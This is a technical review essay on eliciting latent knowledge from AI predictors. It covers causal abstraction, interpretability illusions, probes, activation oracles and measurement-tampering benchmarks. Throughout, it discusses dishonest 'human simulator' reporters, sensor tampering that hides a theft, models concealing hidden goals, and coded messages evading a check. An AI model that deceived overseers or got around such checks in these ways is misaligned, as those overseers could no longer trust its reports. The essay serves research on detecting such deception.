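The downstream penalty measures the order of computation and relies on that order matching the order of events. Interchange tests require the computation to follow the arrows of a person's causal model. A simulation that plays events forward meets both requirements, but a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, may meet neither. It passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer reads a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and adds its results to the list. Training determines what each layer computes.

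Suppose the first frame of a video shows a shadow by the door. An early layer detects the shadow, and a later layer infers that there may be a robber, so the network computes the effect before its cause. If robbers are present in 1% of episodes and cast such a shadow 90% of the time, and something else casts one in 5% of the other episodes, the probability of a robber is 15% with a shadow and 0.1% without. Switching on the network's shadow variable therefore raises its estimate from 0.1% to 15%, although painting a shadow on a real wall would not bring a robber. Setting the robber variable to "absent" leaves the shadow variable unchanged, although a person would expect the shadow to disappear. An honest reporter's answers differ from what a person would expect in both cases because it correctly reports what the network has inferred.

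A transformer can also compute the same fact more than once. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) note that a network may represent a feature in several places, and that normally inactive backup components may take over when someone changes the usual one. In GPT-2 Small, four components in two layers carry information about which of two names the model should not repeat. Changing one copy of a fact may therefore have little effect on the output, and the downstream penalty for reading the fact depends on which copy the reporter uses.

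The network may even predict how a scene will look before it computes what is happening there. In most episodes nothing moves, so an early layer could predict the next frame by copying the last one, and later layers could locate the objects and correct the picture. The network would then have a picture of a safe diamond before it represented the diamond's location, and the downstream penalty would favour a reporter that read the picture.

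| Example | In the world | In the predictor's model | In the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shadow by the door | Robber, then shadow | Robber → shadow | Shadow, then robber |
| A scene where nothing moves | Diamond's location, then picture | Location → picture | Picture, then location |
| A door that sets off a warning light | Door, then light | Possibly light → door | Possibly both in one layer |

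### Matching two models by their dynamics

A translation between two models could ignore the order of computation and compare only how each model predicts the world will change. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposed this for an agent whose goals refer to the states of its old model of the world, and who then adopts a better model with different states.

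Each model has a finite number of hidden states. For every action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of the next state, and a matrix A gives the probabilities of what the agent will observe in each state. Let φ be a map that turns each state of the new model (1) into a probability distribution over states of the old model (0), and let ψ be a map in the other direction. De Blanc wants each model to be able to simulate the other, a condition that computer scientists call bisimulation. To predict what an action does in the new model, one should be able to translate the current state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. The best maps minimize

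Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of the matrices. It is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as the second becomes a worse approximation of the first. (The paper's printed formula has an extra map in each of the terms with A, which makes the matrices impossible to multiply. The form above follows its text.)

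De Blanc tests the method on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares and then learns that it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best of ten computer searches matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and divided the new middle square about equally between the old corridor's two inner squares. As hoped, this moved the goal to the right-hand end of the longer corridor. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

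For the SmartVault, the old model would be a person's and the new model the predictor's. Christiano and colleagues reply with a world X in which someone has tampered with the sensors so that everything looks like an untouched world Y. The honest translation of X is "a situation where the sensors look like Y", but the method favors translating X as Y, because that translation exactly reproduces how people expect the world to behave.

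A small example shows how the preference arises. A person's model has three states: the diamond is safe, the diamond is gone behind a fake screen, or the pedestal is visibly empty. At each step a screen has a 10% chance of ripping, which reveals the empty pedestal. The predictor has the same three states and also X, in which the diamond is gone but the false picture never fails. Nobody acts, so there is only one transition matrix. With the best return map ψ for each translation, the totals are:

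| Translation of X | Total divergence |
|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | 1.386 |
| The diamond is gone behind a fake screen | 1.442 |

Both translations lose information because three states have to represent four. The honest translation is the worse match because it also predicts rips that never happen.

In other cases the dynamics do not determine the translation at all. If a coin lies under a box that no action can open, "heads" and "tails" behave identically, so a map that swaps them scores as well as one that does not.

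### Finding any algorithm in any network

Causal abstraction asks for more than matching dynamics, because the match has to survive changes to the network's internal variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this requirement excludes almost nothing if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complicated. Distributed alignment search normally uses a rotation, but Sutter and colleagues allow any invertible function within each layer. Under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network:

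1. The network has countably many possible inputs, as with text or digital images.
2. Different inputs lead to different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. For every possible output, each layer has some setting of its activations that produces it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to assign one to each variable of the algorithm, with at least one to spare in every layer.
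5. The network gives the right output on every ordinary input.

The theorem covers changes whose values come from running the network on real inputs, as in an interchange test. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights if one ignores rounding.

The proof builds the map so that it contains the algorithm's answers. For example, a layer might have two neurons and only four possible inputs. The map gives the activations for these inputs the codes (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). It assigns the first coordinate to the algorithm's variable V and leaves the second as a spare. Since each coordinate identifies the input, the first is enough to look up V, and the second preserves everything else.

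Copying V from input 3 into input 2 gives the code (3, 2). No ordinary input has this code, so the map can convert it back into any unused activations. We can therefore define the map to give activations that make the network produce the output the algorithm specifies for input 2 with V taken from input 3. The same method works for all 12 mixed codes. The full proof goes through the network layer by layer. Codes and unused activations never run out because there are more real numbers than possible inputs.

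The network doesn't have to compute V, because the map computes what each swap should produce and puts the network in a state that produces it. A reporter trained with such a map could pass interchange tests for a causal model in which unknown tampering does not exist, as long as this model and the predictor forecast the same videos on the test inputs.

A theorem that a map exists doesn't show that training will find it, so Sutter and colleagues also train maps of different complexity. Their first task, which Geiger and colleagues had used to test distributed alignment search, is to judge whether "w = x" and "y = z" have the same truth value. When the map is a rotation, interchange accuracy falls substantially in the network's third layer, which suggests that the two equalities are easier to find in earlier layers. With a more flexible map, accuracy is nearly perfect in every layer, so it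 no longer suggests where the equalities are located. The most complex map scores over 80% even on a network with random weights. However, for an algorithm that simply copies the first item, accuracy stays near 50% with every map, which the researchers attribute to the maps still being too small.

They then use the Pythia family of language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learn the task, but flexible maps align the algorithm with all the models, and reach 100% even on models with random weights. An eight-layer map scores nearly 100% on the largest model throughout training, although that model begins to do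 the task only at about step 3,000. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A swap between different inputs can create a state that neither input produces, so the map may be able to get the right answer even when the network gets both inputs wrong.

The maps work on new test sentences but fail when those sentences contain names that never appeared in training. A developer could reject many false alignments by testing them on new kinds of examples. Testing a reporter this way is harder because the most important new examples are thefts that people cannot detect, so nobody can say what the right result would be.

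One could also restrict the map to rotations. For the largest Pythia model, a rotation's accuracy rises as the model learns the task, and only approaches 100% at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't give a formal reason to trust the rotation over the other maps. Researchers had the same argument about how complex a probe (a small classifier trained on a network's activations) should be, and never settled it. Restricting the map to rotations could also exclude the honest reporter, because a direct translator may need a complicated function, for instance to search a map of the room for a diamond.

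This trick depends on the return half of the map, which determines the network's new state. A developer could prevent the trick by copying a fixed set of the network's own variables, but that works only if those variables always store the relevant fact.

### Several explanations for one small network

Simple maps can leave the choice open too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines networks that compute Boolean functions (rules such as "A and B") and are small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. The researchers find four kinds of ambiguity:

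- Different circuits, or parts of the network, can each reproduce its behaviour.
- One circuit can have several interpretations.
- Several algorithms can align with the same network.
- One algorithm can align with several different subspaces of the activations.

Addition is a simple example of how one network can match several algorithms. Suppose three neurons hold x, y and z, and the output is their sum. An algorithm that first computes x + y passes every interchange test if we assign its intermediate variable to the first two neurons together. An algorithm that first computes y + z also passes every test if we assign its variable to the last two neurons. The network computes neither partial sum, and no swap of these variables can show that one algorithm is better than the other.

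The experiments show that an explanation can pass the usual tests without being unique. They do not establish how many explanations fit a large predictor, because nobody could list them all. The researchers point to a framework that requires an explanation to meet several complementary criteria, which would narrow the choice if the criteria exclude different candidates.

### Changing a fact through an unused pathway

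Makelov and colleagues show how a swap along a single direction can succeed for a misleading reason. Their example network takes a number x and has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x). The output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus the third, so it equals x. The third unit carries x to the output. The first is disconnected, because changing it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 on ordinary inputs but would affect the output if it changed.

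Take x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source. Copying the third unit from the source changes the output to 5. Copying the component along the direction that combines the first two units equally has the same effect, because the activations become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The disconnected unit differs between the two inputs, so copying along this direction also changes the dormant unit, which then affects the output.

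This gives a human simulator a way to pass an interchange test without a complicated map. Suppose the first unit encodes whether viewers will believe the diamond is safe, and the third encodes whether it is really there, with 1 for "safe" and 0 for "gone". The network's output is the predicted weight on the pedestal. Belief and truth always agree in training, so a reporter that reads the combined direction gives the right answers there, and every swap along this direction changes the weight as it should. After an undetectable theft, the units are (1, 0, 0), and the reporter outputs "safe" even though the diamond is gone.

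Makelov and colleagues tested whether this happens in real models by using distributed alignment search on GPT-2 Small, with sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. They searched for a direction that carries the order of the names and measured how much a swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that on average the model came to prefer the wrong name, which was the intended effect of the swap.

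| What the researchers copied | Reduction in preference | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in layer 8's MLP, a block of neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

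In the MLP, most of the effect of copying the direction depends on activity that normally can't influence the output, and copying the whole block has the opposite effect. The direction in the residual stream has neither problem. The misleading direction still works on test sentences with new names, objects and wording, so the kind of test that exposed Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps doesn't expose it. The researchers could even find a stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

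They found the same pattern when they changed facts in a larger version of GPT-2, for example making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The swaps worked, but not when their disconnected part was removed. This may explain an earlier finding that researchers can edit a fact by changing weights in layers that apparently don't store it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute that these directions are illusions. They apply the test to the third unit of the small network, which everyone accepts as a legitimate choice, and calculate that removing its disconnected part would leave only 20% of the effect, so the output would be 1.8 instead of 5.

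That figure comes from leaving the rest of the direction shorter than unit length. A swap along a direction should use a unit vector, and with this correction the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction also keeps its full effect, because only one direction in this network can influence its single output. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't separate the two directions here, although their calculation gives the wrong reason. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

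Wu and colleagues also regard the 4.2% accuracy in the MLP as a failure to find anything. GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the sentences right, and their own searches in other models reach about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so a component that removes half of the model's preference is important even if it rarely changes the answer on its own. Wu and colleagues' objection has some force for a developer who demands high interchange accuracy, but less against the experiment on facts, where the swaps did change the model's answers.

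The two sides nearly agree about the small network. Wu and colleagues point out that a computation such as x − x + x copies its input in two ways, so more than one description is correct. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the hidden layer would make the misleading direction the one that carries the signal. But they argue that a similar rotation in a real model would be an implausible description, because it would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. Their evidence for the good direction in GPT-2 also draws on earlier work that traced which components write the signal and which read it. A developer would rarely know this about a predictor that understands more than people do.

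### When interventions identify the hidden variables

Causal representation learning, a branch of machine learning, studies when data are enough to determine the hidden variables behind them. It assumes that the hidden variables cause one another according to some graph, and that an unknown "mixing function" turns them into the data. It aims to recover both the variables and the graph. For a reporter, the data could be the predictor's activations, and the hidden variables could be the facts those activations represent.

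Ordinary data are usually not enough. Suppose two independent hidden variables, a and b, each follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and we record

x₁ = (a + b)/√2 and x₂ = (a − b)/√2.

These recordings are also independent and normal with variance 1, so nothing in the data shows that a and b are the real variables rather than x₁ and x₂. If an intervention then raises the variance of a to 3, both recordings have variance 2, and their covariance rises from 0 to 1. The variance has changed only along the direction (x₁ + x₂)/√2, which is a, so we can find a without knowing in advance what the intervention changed.

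*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2023) proves that when the mixing function and the causal relationships are linear, one intervention on each hidden variable is enough to identify the model, and that if even one variable has none, different models can fit the data equally well. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) drops the restriction to linear functions but requires more interventions, which must be perfect, meaning that they cut a variable off from its usual causes.

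| Mixing function and causal relationships | Sufficient interventions | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | One perfect intervention per variable | The order and scale of the variables |
| General, with a smooth and invertible mixing function | Two different perfect interventions per variable | The order of the variables, and a separate invertible function of each |

The people training a reporter could meet some of these conditions. They can remove the diamond, move the screen or switch off a camera, and record how the predictor's activations change. They can't do this for tampering they have never thought of, and the linear theorem doesn't identify a variable that no one has intervened on. Episodes run by an AI might include such tampering, but the AI's plans change many things at once, and the theorems need groups of episodes that differ in how a single variable behaves.

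Changing the activations directly doesn't solve this problem. A developer can set any neuron, but to intervene on one hidden variable they need to know which combination of neurons represents it, which is what the method was supposed to find. The mixing function also has to be invertible. The video alone doesn't meet this condition, because a theft and a safe diamond can look the same. The activations might meet it, but only for facts the predictor represents.

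Even if all the conditions held, the theorems would recover the variables without their names. Labels from easy episodes could show which variable stands for the diamond and which of its values means "gone". But the predictor may also have a variable for what viewers believe about the diamond, which would match those labels equally well. The recovered graph might help distinguish the two variables, because viewers' beliefs should depend on the picture, while the diamond's location should not. This difference is less clear for the robber who steals only if nobody will notice, since the diamond's location then depends on a forecast of viewers' beliefs.

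## Experiments on language models

The downstream penalty assumes that a network usually computes what is true before computing what people will see or say. Researchers can look for this order in a language model by reading its activations layer by layer. They can also train a second model to answer questions about the activations, as ELK's reporter would, or alter the activations and check whether the answers change to match. None of these experiments trains a reporter under the full penalty, so they test the penalty's assumptions but not whether the penalty selects an honest reporter.

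Experimenters need to know the right answers to score a test, so they nearly always ask questions that people can answer. A human simulator also passes such a test if the person it imitates would know the answers. A high score is evidence that a reporter is not a human simulator only if the network represents something that person would not know.

### Probing models that make mistakes for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Each model answers correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice but follows a false rule if it contains Bob. In the addition task, the false rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so for 34 + 25 the model accepts 59 for Alice and 69 for Bob.

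The researchers then trained linear probes, which score an example by a weighted sum of one layer's activations. In the main test, they trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true example higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.

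When the prompt mentions Alice, the correct answer is also the answer the model gives, so a probe could learn to track either. The same ambiguity exists between the direct translator and the human simulator. In the middle layers, probes usually kept tracking the correct answer when the prompt mentioned Bob. In later layers, some tracked the model's output instead.

A developer can't choose the layer by checking the probes against correct answers for Bob, because those are the answers the probes are supposed to supply. Mallen and colleagues use only trusted examples, like the ones in the probe's training data, and choose the earliest layer for which

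AUROC − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (AUROC of the best layer − 0.5).

If the best layer reaches 0.90, the rule picks the first layer that reaches 0.88. Like the downstream penalty, it favors early information when this lowers accuracy only slightly. But the probe reads the same layer for every question, so it can't switch to an earlier layer just for the questions where an early clue determines what people will believe.

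With this rule, the best probing method reached an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. A probe trained to give Bob's false answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and one trained on correct answers for Alice scored 0.87, so the method recovered about 75% of the gap between them. It recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions. Results varied widely between tasks. On hard questions, the method recovered 92% of the gap for whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, 49% for subtraction and 40% for science questions.

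The final layer still contains the truth. A probe trained on Bob's prompts with correct labels reached 0.862 there, compared with 0.867 for Alice. Reading an earlier layer therefore helps because the false answer isn't yet there for the probe to pick up, not because the model later discards the truth. The original reason for penalizing late variables was similar.

The order may partly reflect how the researchers made these models. They started with models that could already do many of the tasks and changed the weights only slightly to add Bob's mistakes. When they fine-tuned all the weights instead, the best method's recovery fell from 76% to 69%, averaged over all the models except the largest. A predictor trained on misleading data from the beginning might give different results.

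The wording of the prompts also mattered. One unsupervised method looks for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its negation opposite answers. On Mistral 7B, its recovery fell from 67% to −1% when the prompts varied in style, but was 52% when every varied prompt ended with the same question about factual correctness. The method rarely tracked the model's output. It needs almost no labels, so it could train on questions that nobody can answer, but including such questions lowered its average recovery across all models from 54% to 15%.

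The experiment rules out a dishonest reporter that simply reports what the model is about to say, because the middle-layer probes did not do this. But a human simulator would have passed. An informed person could answer every question, so a variable for "what an informed person would say" would have given the same results as a variable for the truth.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect Bob's answers without labels for them. They modelled how the outputs of the probes from every layer vary on Alice's easy questions, then flagged examples far from the usual pattern. This method can be used to reject an answer but not to find a better one. The best detectors separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. These detectors did less well on datasets where the two sets of answers hardly differed, which suggests that they were responding to more than the change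 of name.

### Later layers that copy errors

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, found a similar pattern in models that had not been trained to make particular mistakes but were shown them in the prompt. For example, a model might see up to 40 reviews, with every positive one labelled "negative" and every negative one labelled "positive", and then have to classify a new review. The study covered 11 models and 14 datasets.

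The researchers tracked how the answer develops across layers using the logit lens, which applies the model's final decoding step to an earlier layer's activations. Prompts with right and wrong labels gave similar accuracy up to a "critical layer", after which wrong labels made the answers less accurate. In GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, the accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

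They also switched off the late layers and measured accuracy again:

| Model | Wrong labels, full model | Wrong labels, late layers off | Right labels, full model | Right labels, late layers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

The standard errors are about 1.5 percentage points, so only GPT-J's improvement is clear from these figures. Even for GPT-J, stopping early recovered little more than a third of the accuracy lost to the wrong labels. The wrong labels affected the early layers less, but those layers didn't contain the answer the model would have given after a correct prompt.

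Switching off only the late attention heads, which bring in information from earlier parts of the text, gave GPT-J nearly all the improvement that came from switching off whole layers. Accuracy with those heads off was 47.6%. Removing five heads narrowed the gap between prompts with correct and incorrect labels by 39% on average. A model can copy a false label only after it has found similar examples in the prompt, so it makes sense that the copying happens late. A predictor need not represent human beliefs that late, because the robber plans around what viewers will notice.

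*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) confirmed the effect, finding overthinking on all its tasks. It let the stopping point vary from one input to the next and obtained higher accuracy on harmful prompts, in some settings without a significant loss on helpful ones.

More recent work suggests that "earlier" should mean before the last few layers, and not as early as possible. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. For each layer ℓ, it calculates

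J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and word position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. The average covers a thousand prompts. The matrix J_ℓ estimates how a small change in one layer affects what the model will say, now or later. Applying it to an activation gives a ranked list of words that the activation generally disposes the model to say.

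In roughly the first third of the layers, these lists are noisy and mostly uninterpretable. In the middle layers they contain abstract concepts, including some that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer, and in the last few layers they shift to the next word. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counts to five, for example, the lens shows "halfway" and "done" in the middle layers. A penalty on late computation would discourage a reporter from using the last layers, but it would have to let the reporter use the middle ones.

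### Benchmarks with falsified measurements

In the experiments with Bob and with wrong labels, the dishonest alternative is a false answer from the model itself, whereas in ELK it is an answer that matches what the sensors show. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets built around the sensor case, one of them based directly on the SmartVault.

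In the SmartVault dataset, each example is a short computer program in which a protector and a robber act on a vault, a list that initially contains a diamond. The three measurements are the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes a diamond. A robber might take the diamond and leave an equally hard rock, while other code fakes the shine reading and the printed description, so that all three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone.

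The training data have a trusted part, in which the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, in which some are false but not labeled as false. In the SmartVault dataset, 10% of the untrusted examples are fake successes and 40% are real ones. A model, the predictor, first learns to predict the measurements. The task is then to tell real successes from fake ones, and the score is the probability that a randomly chosen real success ranks above a randomly chosen fake one.

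A reporter that uses only the measurements gives the same answer in both cases, so it scores 0.5. The benchmark therefore tests for human simulators more directly than Bob's mistakes do, assuming the humans see only the measurements. Humans who also read the program could do better, and a reporter that simulates a careful programmer could pass.

| Dataset | Measurements | Fact to recover | Result |
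|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness and printed description | Is the diamond still there? | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | What an auditor would find in three checks, according to GPT-4 | Does the AI in the story really reach its profit target? | Looking for evidence of tampering worked best, but far from perfectly |
| Text properties | Three features of a rewritten text | Did the original meet a particular condition? | Looking for evidence of tampering beat the baselines |
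| Function correctness | Results of five to ten tests | Is the program correct? | No technique improved much on the baselines |

The technique that looks for evidence of tampering uses failed attempts at tampering, which leave the measurements inconsistent. If the vault is shiny but its printed description contains no diamond, somebody has probably interfered with one of the two. The researchers trained a probe to separate such inconsistent examples from trusted ones, then used it to detect tampering that left every measurement positive. The last two datasets contain no strong evidence of this kind, which Roger and colleagues consider a serious difference from real tampering.

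Exclusion fine-tuning relies more directly on the predictor's causal structure. It assumes that the model first computes whether the diamond is there and whether someone has tampered with each measurement, and then combines these results to predict the measurements. The model is trained to predict each measurement on all the data. It is also trained to predict whether all the measurements are positive, except on untrusted examples where they are all positive. Training therefore never strengthens a link from tampering to the combined prediction, while the trusted examples still link that prediction to the diamond. The paper's text and formula differ on which examples to leave out, and the version described here fits the stated aim. The method performed poorly on the stories.

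Roger and colleagues describe the diamond results inconsistently, writing in one place that no technique came close to a probe trained on the true answers and in another that four did. On the stories, probes trained only on trusted examples scored well below 0.5, so they ranked fake successes above real ones, and they did worse than a reporter that used only the measurements. What the probes learned from easy examples led them to rank hard ones wrongly.

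### Activation oracles

A linear probe answers one question. An activation oracle takes any question in ordinary language, which brings it closer to the reporter in ELK. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by fine-tuning a copy of the model whose activations it will read. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder words. After the second layer, the researchers add an activation v from the original model to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

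h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as the one already there. Training used about a million examples, including questions about a model's hidden instructions and yes-or-no questions about a text. In a third task, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the text that produced the activations it received.

The most demanding tests used models with secrets. Karvonen and colleagues took 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, and asked the oracle for the word. It was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. For instructions hidden in a simple code, the figures were 59% and 52%. But on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that only prompts the model did better than the oracle.

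In another test, the researchers fine-tuned models on facts about 100 fictional people and gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. The oracle correctly named attributes such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time for the open models, up from 5% without oracle training, and 35% of the time for Claude Haiku 3.5.

A reader of those prompts could not have known the secret word or the favourite food, so a simulator of that reader would have failed. This makes the experiments useful tests of whether an oracle reads anything beyond the text. But the experimenters planted the facts themselves, and nobody held a false belief about them that the oracle could repeat. An oracle could recover a secret word and still report that the diamond is safe whenever people would believe it.

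### Reconstructing the text instead

An oracle can often answer by reconstructing the nearby text from the activations and replying as any competent reader would, without reading anything deeper in them. Researchers call this text inversion, and it closely resembles what the human simulator does.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested whether methods that put a model's activations into words reveal anything beyond the model's input text. On one group of datasets, a language model that saw only the text did at least as well as these methods. The researchers also trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary language model. If that language model answers questions as well as a verbalization method does, the method's score is no evidence that it used anything but the text.

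*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that text inversion explained many apparent successes of the public oracles for Qwen3. An oracle is also a capable language model, so it can sometimes answer from what it learned in training. The oracles' answers were often too vague to be wrong, and when the researchers pressed for details, the oracles confidently made them up.

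Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to make text inversion less useful during training. They had a language model split another model's written reasoning into two parts and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from the model's activations on that part. The second part supplies the answer, so nobody has to judge it.

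Replacing one of the original datasets with these questions raised the oracle's score on a new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Reading several layers at once, along with other changes, raised it to 0.435. The best single layer was about 62% of the way through the model.

In one comparison especially relevant to the human simulator, the researchers asked the original oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last activation and 2.10 when given the last 50. With 50, it beat Qwen3-8B, which could read the full text, so a simulator of that reader would have done worse than the oracle, though a better reader might have matched it.

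An oracle may also contain information that its answers don't show. On a test for flattery, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time because it tended to answer "no" to everything. But it tended to give "yes" a higher score when "yes" was right than when it was wrong, and its AUROC was 0.83. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines the related problem of fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. A concept can be present in the activations, and even decodable by other methods, without the oracle reporting it. A "no" from an oracle is therefore weak evidence that the network has not represented a theft.

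*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five measures of confidence on the secret-word task, using four oracles and 6,000 samples for each combination. The oracles' stated confidence carried no useful signal. Scoring each possible answer worked best when the answers could be listed in advance, and agreement among 20 samples worked best for free answers. Bauer and colleagues also used agreement, keeping only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed. This raised precision on secret words from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the questions answered. Agreement protects against random invention, but a human simulator could give the same wrong answer every time.

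Researchers now use oracles for questions that the text does not settle. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether another model represents its situation as a test or as real use. It reads activations at three depths and asks the question with the two options in both orders. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses an oracle as a second check on models that deny having a hidden goal. The truth would not be obvious in either case to someone who read only the model's answers, so these questions are closer to ELK's than a question about a film review is.

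### Inserting a concept

These tests mostly leave the model's activations unchanged or compare two models. A stricter test changes an activation but keeps the text the same, so the experimenters know what is different.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model can report changes made to its own activations. The researchers first find a vector for a concept. For "all caps", they record the model's activations on a text in capital letters and subtract its activations on a control text. They then tell the model that someone may insert a "thought" into its activations and ask whether it notices one. They add the vector in only some of the trials.

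Models sometimes recognised the trials with an insertion and named the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 reported an insertion immediately, before writing anything that could have revealed the concept, and said the concept was related to capital letters. Some other models succeeded less often. *Latent Introspection* (2026) examines whether models can also detect insertions made earlier in a conversation.

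A reporter that relied on the visible text would have failed, because the prompt gave no sign of the concept. Naming the concept is weaker evidence than detecting the insertion, since adding a concept's vector can make related words more likely even if the model detects nothing unusual. The experiment also inserts a concept rather than a fact, so a model given "theft" might mention theft without representing that the diamond was gone or that viewers believed it was.

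### Training models to predict the effects of a change

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned language models to describe what internal features represent, how internal activations affect one another, and which words in the input influence the output. These questions are closer to the ones in causal abstraction. The correct answers came from existing interpretability methods. Researchers can answer the causal questions by changing an activation and observing what the network does.

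Tens of thousands of examples were enough for the models to generalise to some new questions. A model fine-tuned to explain its own computations generally explained them better than another model fine-tuned to do so, even when the other model was considerably more capable. This suggests that part of a model's skill at explaining its computations comes from having access to them.

Simulating a human would be of little help in answering these questions, because most people have no opinion about the effect of changing a particular activation. The labels don't depend on anyone's beliefs, which is an advantage over ELK's ordinary training questions. But the answers describe the network rather than the world, so a model could correctly predict that changing one variable will alter the predicted video without revealing whether that variable represents the diamond or what viewers believe about it.

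### Exchanging one concept for another

The Jacobian lens also allows controlled changes to a model's activations. Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction in them. The researchers measure how strongly an activation points in the directions of two words, swap the two values, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. This resembles an interchange test.

According to Anthropic's summary, the representations found this way affect how the model performs reasoning tasks, and the model can use the same representation for many purposes. For example, once the representation of "France" is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using these representations, it could still hold an ordinary conversation but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions.

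Demski's test needs this kind of shared use, because a single change should alter all the related answers. But the lens finds representations by their effect on what the model is disposed to output. If the model has learned to output what people believe, the lens could find representations of those beliefs. The lens also does not find most of the features in the model's activations, so it could miss knowledge that affects a forecast but is never ready to be put into words.

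### Explanations that rebuild the activation

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a reporter without using any questions. One model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in words. A second model, the reconstructor, reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training minimizes the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the activation and ĥ is the reconstruction. After training, the reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

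This is close to the contest entries that rewarded a reporter for helping a second AI guess the predictor's activations. ARC objected that the reporter could send coded messages. To check for a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code in the wording.

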